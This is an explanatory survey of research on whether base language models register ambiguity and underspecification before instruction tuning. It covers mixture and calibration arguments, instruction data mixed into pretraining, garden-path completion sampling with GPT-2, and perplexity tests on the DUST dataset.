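# Evidence that base language models register ambiguity before instruction tuning

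## Base models, ambiguity and what counts as registering it

A base language model is a neural network that has learned only to predict text. Given the start of a passage, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. Chat assistants begin as base models, which developers then train further on requests and good responses. Much of what people write to an assistant has more than one meaning or leaves something out, so it matters where the ability to handle ambiguity comes from. The later training may supply it, or base models may already treat an ambiguous sentence differently from a clear one, and the later training builds on this. Researchers have investigated this by sampling many continuations of one prompt, comparing the probabilities that models give to paired sentences, and training small classifiers on models' internal states.

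Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe the two stages of training. In pretraining, the model processes web pages, textbooks, academic papers and code, and each step adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The objective rewards only this prediction, not answering a question or getting the answer right. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a base model that receives the instruction "Summarize this text in three sentences" followed by a passage on daylight saving time. The model will probably continue the passage instead of summarizing it. Chan and colleagues add that textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer on purpose to explain the mistake, so a base model may follow "Question: ... Answer:" with an error and then an explanation of why it is wrong.

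Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective and changes the data. Each example pairs a request with a good response, with special markers showing where the request and response start. Only the response tokens count towards the loss (the penalty that training tries to reduce). Developers often follow this with training on human feedback, which uses pairs of responses to the same request and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. A "tuned model" is one that has had either or both kinds of training.

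### Ambiguous, underspecified, vague

"Andrei looked at the green bag with a telescope" is ambiguous. Either Andrei looked through the telescope or the telescope was in the bag, and each reading has its own sentence structure. "Don't spend too much" is underspecified because it leaves out what the listener should not spend, but the listener doesn't have to choose between two meanings of the words. Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle (2024) give both examples in *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* They point out that every ambiguous sentence is also underspecified, since some further fact would settle which reading holds, but not every underspecified sentence is ambiguous.

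A sentence can be vague without being ambiguous or leaving anything out. "The bag is heavy" has one meaning, but no exact weight separates heavy bags from the rest. Someone who knew a borderline bag's weight to the gram could still hesitate to call it heavy.

These are all properties of a sentence, but a task can also be ambiguous even when every sentence in it is clear. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction with "the nurse handed the doctor her phone". If the task is to say who "her" refers to, the task is clear but the input lacks the information needed to answer. If a model is instead shown "The duck is in the canyon" with the label X and asked to label more sentences in the same way, the sentence is clear but the task is ambiguous. X might mean "mentions an animal" or "mentions an outdoor place", and one example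 isn't enough to determine which.

### Why predicting text spreads probability over readings

Let x be a piece of text, y a continuation and r a reading of x. Then

p(y|x) = Σ_r p(r|x) p(y|x,r)

Here p stands for frequencies in written text. The term p(r|x) is the share of writers of x who meant r, and p(y|x,r) is the share of those writers who continued with y. Statisticians call the formula a mixture because it weights each reading's continuations by how common the reading is and adds them up.

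Training pushes a model towards this mixture for a reason that has nothing to do with meaning. Write q(y|x) for the probability that the model gives to y. Its average loss on x is

−Σ_y p(y|x) log q(y|x)

and this equals the entropy of p (how evenly probability is spread over outcomes, zero when one outcome is certain) plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p, a measure of mismatch that is zero only when the two agree. Training cannot touch the entropy of the text. All it can do is shrink the mismatch, and the mismatch vanishes only when q reproduces the mixture. The same holds for continuations of many tokens, because the log-probability of a sequence is the sum of the log-probabilities of its steps.

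Suppose that three quarters of the people who write "He walked to the bank and" mean a financial bank and one quarter mean a riverbank, and that only three words ever come next.

| Next word | Money reading | River reading | Mixture (0.75 / 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deposited | 0.5 | 0 | 0.375 |
| waited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| fished | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The entropy of the mixture is −Σ p log₂ p = 0.531 + 0.5 + 0.375, or about 1.41 bits. If the context had settled the reading either way, two words would each have had probability 0.5 and the entropy would have been exactly 1 bit. So the ambiguity adds about 0.41 bits. This is less than the 0.81 bits of uncertainty about the reading itself, because "waited" is equally likely under both readings and so doesn't help distinguish them.

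A model that gives almost no weight to the river meaning might assign the three words probabilities of 0.49, 0.5 and 0.01. Its average loss would be about 1.72 bits, compared with 1.41 for the mixture. Its loss is high each time "fished" appears in the training data, so training will raise that word's probability above 0.01.

This is a good argument that a well-trained base model should spread its probability, but a poor argument that the model represents readings. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any variable substituted for r, even the day of the week on which the author was writing. It also holds for a word-pair counter, a table that records how often each word was followed by every other word. After "bank", the counter's tallies might cover "account", "manager" and "erosion" in proportions that exactly match the mixture for the one-word context "bank", since the corpus contains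 both uses. No entry in the table stands for a reading, however. The counter's response to evidence reveals this, because the tallies do not change when "He took his fishing rod to the" comes before "bank".

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer a stronger link between text prediction and meaning. They group a model's possible answers to a question by meaning and ask whether the model is calibrated over these groups, so that when the largest group has 70% of the probability, for example, it is right 70% of the time. They prove that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no rule such as "whenever the largest group has 70%, scale it down" would lower its loss. Two further steps have only partial proofs. The first is that pretraining leaves no easily learned improvement of this sort unused, and the second is that such a rule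 is easy to learn if the model can already compute, before and during its answer, how its answers will divide among the groups.

The tests supported the theory. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question. Nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including small ones. When the same base models reasoned step by step through mathematics problems, they were no longer well calibrated, as the theory predicts when a model cannot compute its final answer in advance.

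The theorem allows any grouping, so in principle it covers groups of continuations that share a reading. But the tests used trivia and mathematics questions with one right answer. Calibration is also measured on average, so a model could be perfectly calibrated while giving every two-way ambiguity the same 60/40 split, regardless of the sentence.

The theory also applies differently to instruction tuning and preference training, because it depends on the text-prediction loss, which instruction tuning still uses and preference training does not. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage and found that the base model (Mistral-7B) and its instruction-tuned descendant were better calibrated than a version that also had preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their tuned counterparts. On average,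 tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% and a standard measure of calibration error by 13.1%. A tuned model's probabilities are therefore a less direct guide to the frequencies of text, and the mixture argument is weaker for tuned models.

### Four claims of rising strength

To register ambiguity, in the sense used from here on, is to differ systematically between ambiguous and clear inputs, in output probabilities or in internal states. That is a low bar, and it leaves room for several quite different findings:

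1. A base model's outputs vary more after ambiguous inputs than after clear ones.
2. The variation follows the readings.
3. The model's internal states carry the distinction between ambiguous and clear inputs.
4. The model uses the distinction to work out what a speaker wants.

Greater variation is the easiest of these to find and to misread. If "He walked home and" has four equally likely next words, its next-word entropy is 2 bits, compared with 1.41 bits for the ambiguous bank sentence, even though it has only one reading. A model may also spread its answers because it lacks the relevant fact (epistemic uncertainty) rather than because several answers are valid (aleatoric uncertainty).

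Sampling itself also adds to the spread of a model's outputs. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, had base models of up to 72 billion parameters continue encyclopedia articles, stories and programs. The entropy at each step rose as the output grew longer, while the models' loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. Small errors enter the context and disrupt the text that follows. On prose, larger models did hardly better than smaller ones. Some of the spread in long continuations is therefore accumulated error, so a fair comparison of ambiguous and clear prompts needs outputs of similar length.

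Showing that the variation follows the readings takes more work, because someone has to sort the outputs by meaning. *The Language Model Understood the Prompt was Ambiguous* (Aina and Linzen, 2021) did this by estimating the probability of each reading from the share of sampled completions that fit it. Semantic entropy also groups outputs by meaning, and it measures spread over those groups instead of over exact wordings. The word-pair counter passes a lax version of this test, since words from both readings of "bank" appear in its output, but it fails once the experimenter adds a cue that should rule out one reading. Evidence that the shares shift with context is therefore much stronger than evidence that both readings appear. A model that shifts in the right direction has also begun to resolve the ambiguity, that is, to use further evidence to pick the intended reading.

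Evidence about internal states usually comes from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a hidden state (the vector of numbers a model computes for a token at a given layer). If the probe can tell ambiguous from clear sentences, the hidden states contain information that separates the two. That information may not be about ambiguity itself. If the ambiguous sentences in the test set are shorter or contain more prepositions, a probe can succeed on length or prepositions alone. A successful probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information in later computation. The list is therefore not a strict hierarchy, because a hidden state could mark a sentence as ambiguous while the model's output commits to a single reading every time.

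The claim about speakers requires intent inference, which means estimating what a particular speaker wants from their words and the context. Text frequencies alone are not enough for this, because the weight p(r|x) reflects what writers of those words usually meant, and a given speaker may be unusual. Chan and colleagues argue that in logical reasoning, base models can produce valid conclusions as by-products of simple patterns in text, such as completing a sentence with whichever name has not yet occurred twice. The same concern applies here, since a base model that gives the intended reading may just have produced the most common continuation. To rule this out, an experiment has to hold the words fixed and vary what the speaker wants, preferably so that the right reading is sometimes the rare one.

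### Instruction data inside base models

Even before instruction tuning, any large model trained on web text has already been trained on instructions, because the web is full of forum questions with replies, exercises with solutions, recipes and interviews. In recent years developers have also deliberately added instruction data to pretraining.

The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, which published the training data along with the models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of training that produce the base model: pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens of selected material, and training on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens to teach the model to handle long documents. Of the midtraining tokens, 1.1% come from Tülu 3 SFT, a collection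 made for instruction tuning, and 5.0% from Flan, an older set of language tasks recast as instructions. Synthetic question-and-answer sets make up about 14%, and worked reasoning traces about 8%. The developers say they included the instructions and traces "to lay groundwork for post-training", their term for everything that turns a base model into a tuned one. The long-document stage takes two thirds of its tokens from the same midtraining mix.

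Ettinger and colleagues trained on the mix with and without the instructions and reasoning traces, at equal length. Including them raised the average score on the base-model benchmarks from 48.8 to 50.7 and improved every category, though the comparison does not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the traces. The researchers also tried keeping the special markers that divide a chat into turns. The base model then emitted the markers in its own output, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.43 to 0, mostly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. So they removed the markers and joined the messages with line breaks, and the finished base model was trained on a great many assistant conversations as plain text.

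Chat data also influenced the selection of ordinary web pages for the first stage. To grade pages for quality, the developers trained a classifier whose examples of good text included UltraChat and WildChat, two collections of conversations with chatbots. The best-scoring pages could appear up to seven times in the training data, so even what looks like raw web text leans towards pages that resemble an assistant's replies.

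Olmo 3 is unusual mainly in how much its developers disclose. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate family midtrained on the same mix. NVIDIA (2026), in *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, lists synthetic data in the style of instruction tuning among the ingredients of a 20-trillion-token pretraining run, along with questions and answers generated from the training portions of public benchmarks. The Qwen Team (2025), in *Qwen3 Technical Report*, used earlier models to write trillions of tokens of pretraining text for Qwen3 in formats that include question-answering and instructions. The *Qwen Technical Report* (2023) already mentions instruction data in pretraining. Tuned models can also influence later base models. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), instruction-tuned Qwen2 models graded the pretraining data for the next generation and wrote some of it.

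*A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025) cites experiments in which instruction data making up about 1% of training samples significantly reduced the amount of instruction tuning needed afterwards.

The term "base model" still refers to a definite stage of training, but that stage can no longer be assumed to be free of instructions. In a recent model family, comparing base and tuned models measures the effect of more instruction training and of preference training, rather than of a first exposure to instructions. If a 2025 base model registers ambiguity, its developers' instruction data could be part of the reason.

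Older models are cleaner in this respect. GPT-2, from 2019, learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages written before chat assistants were common. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) uses OpenAI's davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model because outsiders cannot rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on the output of other language models. Olmo 3 allows a more direct check because its developers released the intermediate checkpoints. An experimenter could run the same ambiguity test on the model before and after midtraining. The difference would show what midtraining contributed, though the chat-trained page filter would have affected both results.

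## Sampling sentence endings from GPT-2

A base model is better at continuing a text than at answering questions about it. So a natural way to find out which reading of an ambiguous sentence is more likely under the model is to give it the beginning of the sentence and let it write the rest. Aina and Linzen introduced this method in 2021 and applied it to GPT-2 and to an LSTM, an older kind of neural network.

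They took their sentences from research on human reading. Most people who read "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" first take the deer to be what the man hunted, and have to revise this when they reach "ran". Psycholinguists call these garden-path sentences. The ambiguity is temporary, so the experimenter has to cut the sentence before the word that settles it. The method then has four steps:

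1. Give the model the start of a sentence whose structure is still open.
2. Sample 100 completions, drawing each token at random according to the model's probabilities.
3. Run a parser (a program that works out grammatical structure) on every completed sentence.
4. Take the share of completions with each structure as the model's probability for that reading.

The alternative to sampling is to look up the probabilities of one or two next words that show which reading the model favors. Hanna and Mueller (2024) did this with Pythia-70m, a small base model, in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. After "The guitarist knew the song", a period makes the song the object of "knew", while "was" makes it the subject of a new clause. But a new clause can continue with many words other than "was". Hanna and Mueller say that they would ideally add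 up the probabilities of all full continuations of each kind, but that this is computationally infeasible. Sampling estimates those sums without listing every continuation, and it also finds continuations that nobody thought of in advance.

Sampling makes the estimate less precise. If the true share is 0.27, the standard error with 100 completions is √(0.27 × 0.73 / 100), or about 0.044, so the estimate for a single prompt could easily fall anywhere between 0.18 and 0.36. A reading with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of never appearing in the sample. Nair and Oh (2026), in *Clozing the Gap*, found that this imprecision matters in practice. GPT-2's word probabilities predicted human reading times less well when they were estimated from a few dozen samples than when they were taken directly from the model.

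Parsers also make mistakes. In *A Scalable Pipeline for Estimating Verb Frame Frequencies Using Large Language Models*, Morgan and Flinker (2025) had a standard parser and GPT-4o analyze the same model-written sentences, and the two agreed on only 45% of them. Their task was to identify all of a verb's arguments, which is harder than choosing between two structures. Still, a parser that mislabels 3 completions in 100 could produce a share of 0.03 when the true share is zero.

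### Results for three ambiguities

| Fragment contains | One reading | Other reading | GPT-2's average share for the other reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| "understood the contract" | The contract is what someone understood | The contract begins a clause ("understood the contract would change") | 0.27 |
| "left the party" | The party is what someone left | The party begins the main clause ("Even though the band left the party went on") | about 0.03 |
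| "pants suit" | "Suit" is a noun ("the pants suit was expensive") | "Suit" is a verb ("the pants suit me") | about 0.4 |

With two readings, the entropy is at most 1 bit. A share of 0.27 gives −0.27 log₂ 0.27 − 0.73 log₂ 0.73, or about 0.84 bits. A share of 0.03 gives about 0.19 bits. GPT-2's uncertainty is therefore high for "understood the contract" and low for "left the party", although both are grammatically ambiguous.

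The 0.27 is an average over many prompts, so it does not show that the model is uncertain about any one of them. If GPT-2 always produced the clause reading for 27 prompts out of 100 and never for the other 73, the average would still be 0.27, but the entropy for every prompt would be zero. The entropy of an average share is at least as high as the average of the entropies, so the average entropy per prompt is at most 0.84 bits. Showing that the model is uncertain about a particular prompt requires the share for that prompt.

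Prompts are likely to differ because verbs differ in how often they take an object. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled*, measured this on Wikipedia for each of their verbs. The proportion ranged from 0.102 for "sail" to 0.775 for "explore".

The low average is more informative, because if the mean share is 0.03, at most one prompt in ten can have a share of 0.3 or more. Otherwise the mean would be higher. So GPT-2 is close to certain about most of the "left the party" prompts, however much the share varies between them.

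Hanna and Mueller's results for Pythia-70m are partly different. They also found a preference for the object reading in sentences of the "left the party" type. But in the "knew the song" type, which has the same structure as "understood the contract", Pythia-70m gave more probability to "was" than to a period. This could be partly due to the measure, because a period is only one of many ways to continue after an object. A second check that did not rely on those two tokens gave similar results, though, so the two models may simply favor different readings of this type of sentence.

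### Cues and blends

A model that keeps two readings open should drop one when the text rules it out. Aina and Linzen tested this by adding cues to the prompts. Early cues come before the ambiguous noun phrase, like "that" in "understood that the contract" or the comma in "left, the party". Late cues come after it, like "would" in "the contract would" or "went" in "the party went". The cues shifted GPT-2's completions towards the correct reading, and the model often settled on it.

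A model that only counts word pairs could not use the early cues, because the last word of the fragment stays the same. A table of five-word sequences could use them only if it had stored the right sequence.

Late cues were less effective, and ungrammatical blends of the two structures reached 25% of GPT-2's completions. One such blend might be "Even though the band left the party went on for hours, they never came back". The words "went on" make the party the subject of the main clause, but the text after the comma reads as if the main clause had not yet started.

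The blends could mean that both readings are active at once, or that GPT-2 fails to track the structure after an unusual sequence of words. Either way, they are a problem for the method, which must assign each completion to one reading or the other.

Aina and Linzen also compared the sampled shares with surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. If the shares are meaningful, the word that forces the rarer reading should have lower surprisal when that reading has a larger share of the samples. The two measures largely agreed, with correlations of −0.70 and −0.81, which means the shares account for about half and two thirds of the variation in surprisal, respectively.

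However, surprisal doesn't depend only on which readings are open. In one type of garden-path sentence, readers take more than 300 milliseconds longer over the critical words than over the same words in a clear version, while GPT-2's surprisal predicts a difference of about 8 milliseconds. One possible explanation is that language models keep more readings open than people can. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) tested this with models that build explicit parses and keep between 1 and 1,000 at a time. Small limits above one produced larger effects, but they were still far too small to match the human slowdown. Even after every parse with the correct reading was removed, the models gave appreciable probability to a next word that was ungrammatical under the only reading left, so its surprisal was still too low. Low surprisal at the critical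 word therefore doesn't prove that the correct reading was open beforehand. The sampled completions have an advantage here because they show the structure itself.

### Temperature, cutoffs and beam search

The share of completions estimates a model's probability for a reading only if the samples come from the model's own distribution. Most software changes that distribution before sampling. The usual control is temperature. As *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) sets out, a temperature T replaces each token's probability q(w) with

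q(w)^(1/T) / Σ_v q(v)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all tokens v. At T = 1 nothing changes. Lower values move probability towards the likeliest tokens, and higher values even it out.

Suppose a single choice between two tokens decides the reading. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared and then rescaled, so a probability of 0.27 falls to 0.12 and one of 0.03 falls to 0.001. At the original temperature, a sample of 100 completions has a 95% chance of including the 0.03 reading at least once. At T = 0.5, the chance is about 9%, and an experimenter would probably report that the model had only one reading.

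Nucleus sampling can remove the rarer reading. It keeps the most likely tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold, such as 0.95, and discards the rest. In the two-token example, a token with a probability of 0.97 reaches the threshold alone, so the other token is never sampled. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which measures how language models choose numbers, points out that small differences in probability near the threshold can determine whether a token can be sampled at all.

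Aina and Linzen also looked at beam search, which extends the few most probable sequences at each step and returns the best ones, rather than sampling. Counting how many of these sequences follow each reading can give a badly misleading picture of how probable the readings are. For example, one reading might have a total probability of 0.6, spread evenly over 60 continuations, and another 0.4, spread evenly over 10. Each continuation of the first would have a probability of 0.01, and each of the second 0.04. The ten most probable continuations would then all belong to the second reading, even though the first is more likely overall.

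These settings matter in comparisons of base and tuned models. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) found that instruction-tuned Qwen models had much lower semantic entropy than base ones when both wrote comments on news stories, across a range of temperatures. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, instruction tuning also lowered the entropy of the answers in every pair of models. If the tuned model also runs at a lower temperature, readers cannot separate the effect of tuning from the effect of temperature.

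### Ambiguity or frequency?

GPT-2's near-certainty about "left the party" is hard to reconcile with a general ambiguity signal that rises whenever a sentence has two readings. An entropy threshold that flagged "understood the contract" as ambiguous would classify "left the party" as clear. A cue can also reverse the model's preferred reading without changing the entropy. If adding a comma raised the share of the main-clause reading from 0.03 to 0.97, the entropy would be 0.19 bits both before and after.

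The near-certainty is probably also correct, because the missing comma is evidence about the structure and a model trained on written text ought to use it. Writers normally put a comma after "left" when the party begins a new clause, as Hanna and Mueller observe of such sentences. If half of the people who write "Even though the band left" intend no object, 95% of those add the comma, and "the party" is an equally common next phrase in both groups, then the new-clause reading accounts for 0.025 / (0.025 + 0.5) of the fragments without a comma. This is about 0.05, which is close to GPT-2's figure.

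Aina and Linzen suggest that GPT-2's preferences come from its training data. If so, 0.27 might just be how often similar verbs introduce a clause. Morgan and Flinker's results partly fit this. They had GPT-4o-mini, a tuned model, write 100 sentences for each of 476 verbs. They then compared how often each verb took an object in those sentences and in sentences that linguists had parsed by hand. The model's proportions explained about 40% of the variation between verbs when GPT-4o parsed the generated sentences, and 19% when the standard parser did.

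Copying frequencies is compatible with registering ambiguity, since the mixture argument predicts that a good model will reproduce those frequencies. The more general the copied pattern is, the stronger the evidence. A preference that extends to new words in the same grammatical structure would be much stronger evidence than a stored count for the phrase "understood the contract", which would show little.

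Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, measured how closely base Pythia models follow counts of five-word sequences in Wikipedia. The rank correlation was 0.57 for the 70-million-parameter model and 0.44 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. So word-sequence counts influence the models, but less as model size increases, and GPT-2 is small by current standards.

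### Newer models and human completions

In *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) extended the method to test whether a reading that the text has ruled out still influences what a model writes next. The study covered 24 models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-70B, and 17 were base models. Each model received a complete garden-path sentence, such as the one about the man and the deer, followed by a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". The sentence and the fragment never shared a content word, so a stored phrase could not carry over from one to the other.

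Ding sampled completions from 12 of the models, nine of them base, at temperature 1 with no cutoff. Ding then used rules based on parts of speech to determine whether "washed" had an object, because garden-path sentences mislead automatic parsers. To separate the abandoned reading from the effects of the comma and the verb, Ding used versions of the first sentence with and without a comma, and matching pairs with a verb that cannot take an object ("While the man slept the deer ran into the woods"). After these corrections, the garden-path sentence raised the proportion of completions with an object by 5.0 percentage points on average.

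Measuring probabilities directly gave a clearer result. Averaged over 22 models, the abandoned reading roughly doubled the odds that a model would treat the next noun phrase as an object. This was about three quarters of the effect of a sentence in which the noun phrase actually was an object. The estimate was positive in every model, though in Pythia-160M it was indistinguishable from zero. GPT-2 and the larger Pythia models showed the effect, so it doesn't depend on the instruction data in newer base models' pretraining.

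Local word patterns explain only part of this. The passive sentence "While the man was hunted the deer ran into the woods" contains the string "hunted the deer", but the deer cannot be the object of "hunted". The effect of this sentence was typically 12% as large as that of the garden-path sentence, but 45% as large in Llama-3.1-70B.

For Aina and Linzen's cue results, this means that the incorrect reading can still affect the next sentence even after a model has completed the current one correctly.

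Ding's experiment follows one that van Gompel and colleagues ran with people in 2006. Their participants gave the second verb an object in 33.6% of completions after a garden-path sentence and in 29.1% after the version with a comma. The raw difference was reliably in the same direction in only 4 of Ding's 12 language models. In Llama-3.1-70B, objects were 17.6 percentage points less common after the garden-path sentence.

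The cause was punctuation. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of a model's completions were garden-path sentences without a comma, compared with 0.2% to 2.4% after the comma version. The models were continuing the style of the text as well as its grammar. These completions have no object after the first verb, and once Ding excluded them, the difference was positive in all 12 models. Human participants had spoken their completions aloud, so this problem could not arise.

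The 29% also helps interpret GPT-2's 0.03, although the two figures are not directly comparable because Ding's fragments stop at the verb. One example of a writer who omits the comma can be enough to make a normally rare structure common. So a model that is nearly certain of one reading of a bare fragment may still be able to produce the other.

Base models only roughly match the spread of words people choose when completing ordinary sentences. Jacobs and Grobol used 3,085 sentence openings for which at least 100 people each had supplied the next word. The best Pythia model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the human proportions. Words that three quarters of people chose received a probability of only about 0.25. Larger models matched people better, although they usually predict reading times less well. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) had already found GPT-2 poorly calibrated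 to the variety of human answers. These studies compared single words, not sentence structures, so a model could still balance the possible readings as people do while choosing different words from theirs.

Other researchers present the whole garden-path sentence and ask about its meaning. Amouyal and colleagues asked questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" and counted "no" as correct because the sentence doesn't state that he did. People answered such questions correctly 37% of the time, and the best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, did so 78% of the time. Instruction tuning had little effect on how closely a model's pattern of errors resembled that of people. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that GPT-5's accuracy was 46.8% on garden-path sentences and 93.7% on other difficult structures.

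Such questions do not measure the same thing as completions. Ding compared the two sentence by sentence in the ten models that could answer the control questions, and found no positive relationship between wrongly answering "yes" and carrying the abandoned reading into later text. Both measures were reliable on their own, so noise doesn't explain the mismatch.

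## Scoring underspecified sentences with base models

A researcher who samples completions has to work out afterwards which reading each one fits. Another method is to write the texts in advance and compare the probabilities a model assigns to them. Wildenburg and colleagues did this with DUST, a dataset of 2,123 underspecified English sentences, each with a more specified counterpart. They wanted to know what base models can do, so they used GPT-2 XL, OPT-13B, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, along with one instruction-tuned model, Flan-T5.

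Most of the underspecified sentences in DUST are missing information, and at most a quarter are ambiguous. The largest group, 1,613 sentences, comes from wikiHow, a site of how-to articles, where an editor later inserted words to make each instruction clearer. Another 273 come from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of pronoun interpretation, and 237 come from LAVA, a collection of ambiguous sentences clarified by an accompanying image or video. DUST does not cover words with several meanings, like "bank", because the researchers could not build closely matched pairs for them.

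### Correct and swapped labels

In the first experiment, each model scored two versions of a short text. One version labeled "Don't spend too much" as an underspecified sentence and "Don't spend too much cash" as its more specified counterpart. The other version swapped the two sentences. Wildenburg and colleagues counted the model as correct if the version with the correct labels had lower perplexity.

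Both versions contain the same words, so a rare word or a long sentence doesn't favor either one. The researchers also reversed the order of the labels, so a model that gave a higher score whenever the shorter sentence came first, regardless of the labels, would be right half the time. Because "underspecified" is an uncommon word, they also tried other descriptions, such as "ambiguous" and "contains little detail".

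Mistral 7B had an accuracy of 0.74, Llama 2 0.65, OPT-13B 0.55 and GPT-2 XL 0.53. All four were significantly above chance, while Flan-T5 was not. Mistral did best (0.85) on sentences such as "Andrei approached Danny; Yevgeni, too", where it is unclear whether Yevgeni approached someone or someone approached him. It scored 0.79 on sentences with two possible structures.

As a control, the researchers used the same format with very positive and very negative sentences. Every model scored at least 65%, and the average was 75%. They concluded that the models could handle the format and that the lower scores on DUST were due to difficulty with underspecification. But the control scores also suggest that the format itself lowers accuracy a lot, since very positive and very negative sentences should be easy to tell apart. Mistral's 0.74 may be close to the highest score possible on this test.

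A bigger concern is sentence length. In the wikiHow pairs, the more specified sentence has added words, so a model that associates "more specified" or "a lot of detail" with longer sentences would label these pairs correctly without detecting that anything was missing. The Winograd pairs lack this cue, because the researchers made the sentence clear by changing the gender or number of a noun. All the models did very badly on sentences with unclear pronouns, most of which come from the Winograd set. Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that the models had seen the Winograd sentences in training, which would lower their perplexity, but this is not very convincing, because both versions of the text contain both sentences. The missing length cue seems at least as likely an explanation. But length cannot explain everything, since some of the LAVA pairs differ only in a word like "with" or "through".

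These models date from 2019 to 2023. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer base models: Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2.5 7B and a later version of Mistral 7B. They also examined which words produced the difference in perplexity. One DUST sentence describes a tree that crashed through a roof and continues "Now, I have to get it removed". The specified version uses "trees" and "them", so the pronoun can only refer to the trees. Prins and colleagues reasoned that if a model recognizes the ambiguity, most of the difference should come from these words.

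The models had high accuracy on DUST, but accuracy was unrelated to the share of the difference that fell on the key words. But on a second measure, which compares the average key word with a typical word and accounts for the direction of the effect, the key words had more influence in DUST than in the other tasks, and for some sentences they accounted for the whole difference. Requiring this for every sentence would be too strict, because a label such as "ambiguous" can change the probability a model assigns to every later word.

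There is also some evidence that models treat ambiguity and missing detail differently. Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026), in *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories after replacing pairs of words with invented ones. "Structalade" replaced both "structure" and "marmelade", giving it two unrelated meanings. Another invented word replaced both "mango" and "papaya", so it was general rather than ambiguous. In the models' internal states, context separated the two meanings of the ambiguous words, but the general words stayed general. If larger models do the same, DUST's overall accuracy combines two different abilities and mostly measures how models handle missing detail.

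### Continuations that fit one reading

The second experiment used only the sentences from LAVA, without labels. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", each model scored two continuations: "That is, Danny had a telescope" and "That is, Andrei had a telescope". Wildenburg and colleagues also wrote two specified versions of the sentence, one for each reading. They expected the two continuations to have similar perplexities after the underspecified sentence and different ones after a specified sentence. However, the difference in perplexity was not significantly smaller after underspecified sentences in any of the models.

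This is awkward for the claim that base models spread probability over readings. Suppose that a continuation is 20 times as probable when it fits the intended reading as when it doesn't. After a specified sentence, the gap between the continuations is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. After an ambiguous sentence with two equally common readings, it is zero. Even if nine writers in ten intend the same reading, the ratio of the probabilities is

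(0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 1) = 18.1 / 2.9

or about 6.2, which is a gap of 2.6 bits. A model that reproduced the mixture should therefore show a noticeable difference between ambiguous and clear sentences.

However, the models did poorly on the clear sentences too. When nothing connected the sentence to the continuation, only Llama 2 7B preferred the fitting continuation significantly more often than chance. Accuracy improved when "That is" linked the two, and improved further when the text spelled out the comparison ("Therefore, it is more likely that Danny had a telescope than Andrei"). Mistral was the most accurate with the spelled-out comparison. If a model does not reliably prefer the fitting continuation after a clear sentence, its scores after an ambiguous one are weak evidence about readings.

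The measure could also hide a real effect. A model may prefer "Andrei had a telescope" just because Andrei was the last person mentioned. If this preference is b bits and the correct reading shifts the comparison by L bits, the gap is |b + L| after one specified version, |b − L| after the other, and |b| after an evenly ambiguous sentence.

With b = 3 and L = 1, the specified versions have gaps of 4 and 2, which average 3, the same as the ambiguous sentence's gap. The experiment would find no difference, even though the model responded correctly to every change of reading. This happens whenever L is smaller than |b|. The fitting continuation then scores higher after only one of the two specified versions, so accuracy is 50%. The models' poor accuracy on clear sentences and the missing ambiguity effect could therefore have the same cause.

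In one published example, the choice of connecting words affected the results far more than the ambiguity did. For "Andrei looked at Danny holding a yellow bag", Mistral's perplexities for the two continuations differed by 48.5 with no connecting words, 12.8 with "That is" and 2.9 with the explicit comparison. For a specified version of the sentence, they differed by 32.6, 13.3 and 5.8.

The continuations are also odd as text. Hardly anyone writes "Danny looked at Andrei, who had a telescope. Andrei had a telescope." The second sentence is true but redundant, so a model trained on ordinary writing is likely to assign it a low probability. Wildenburg and colleagues suspect that their continuations are more like conclusions than probable next sentences. This would help explain why adding "That is" improved accuracy, since those words normally introduce a restatement.

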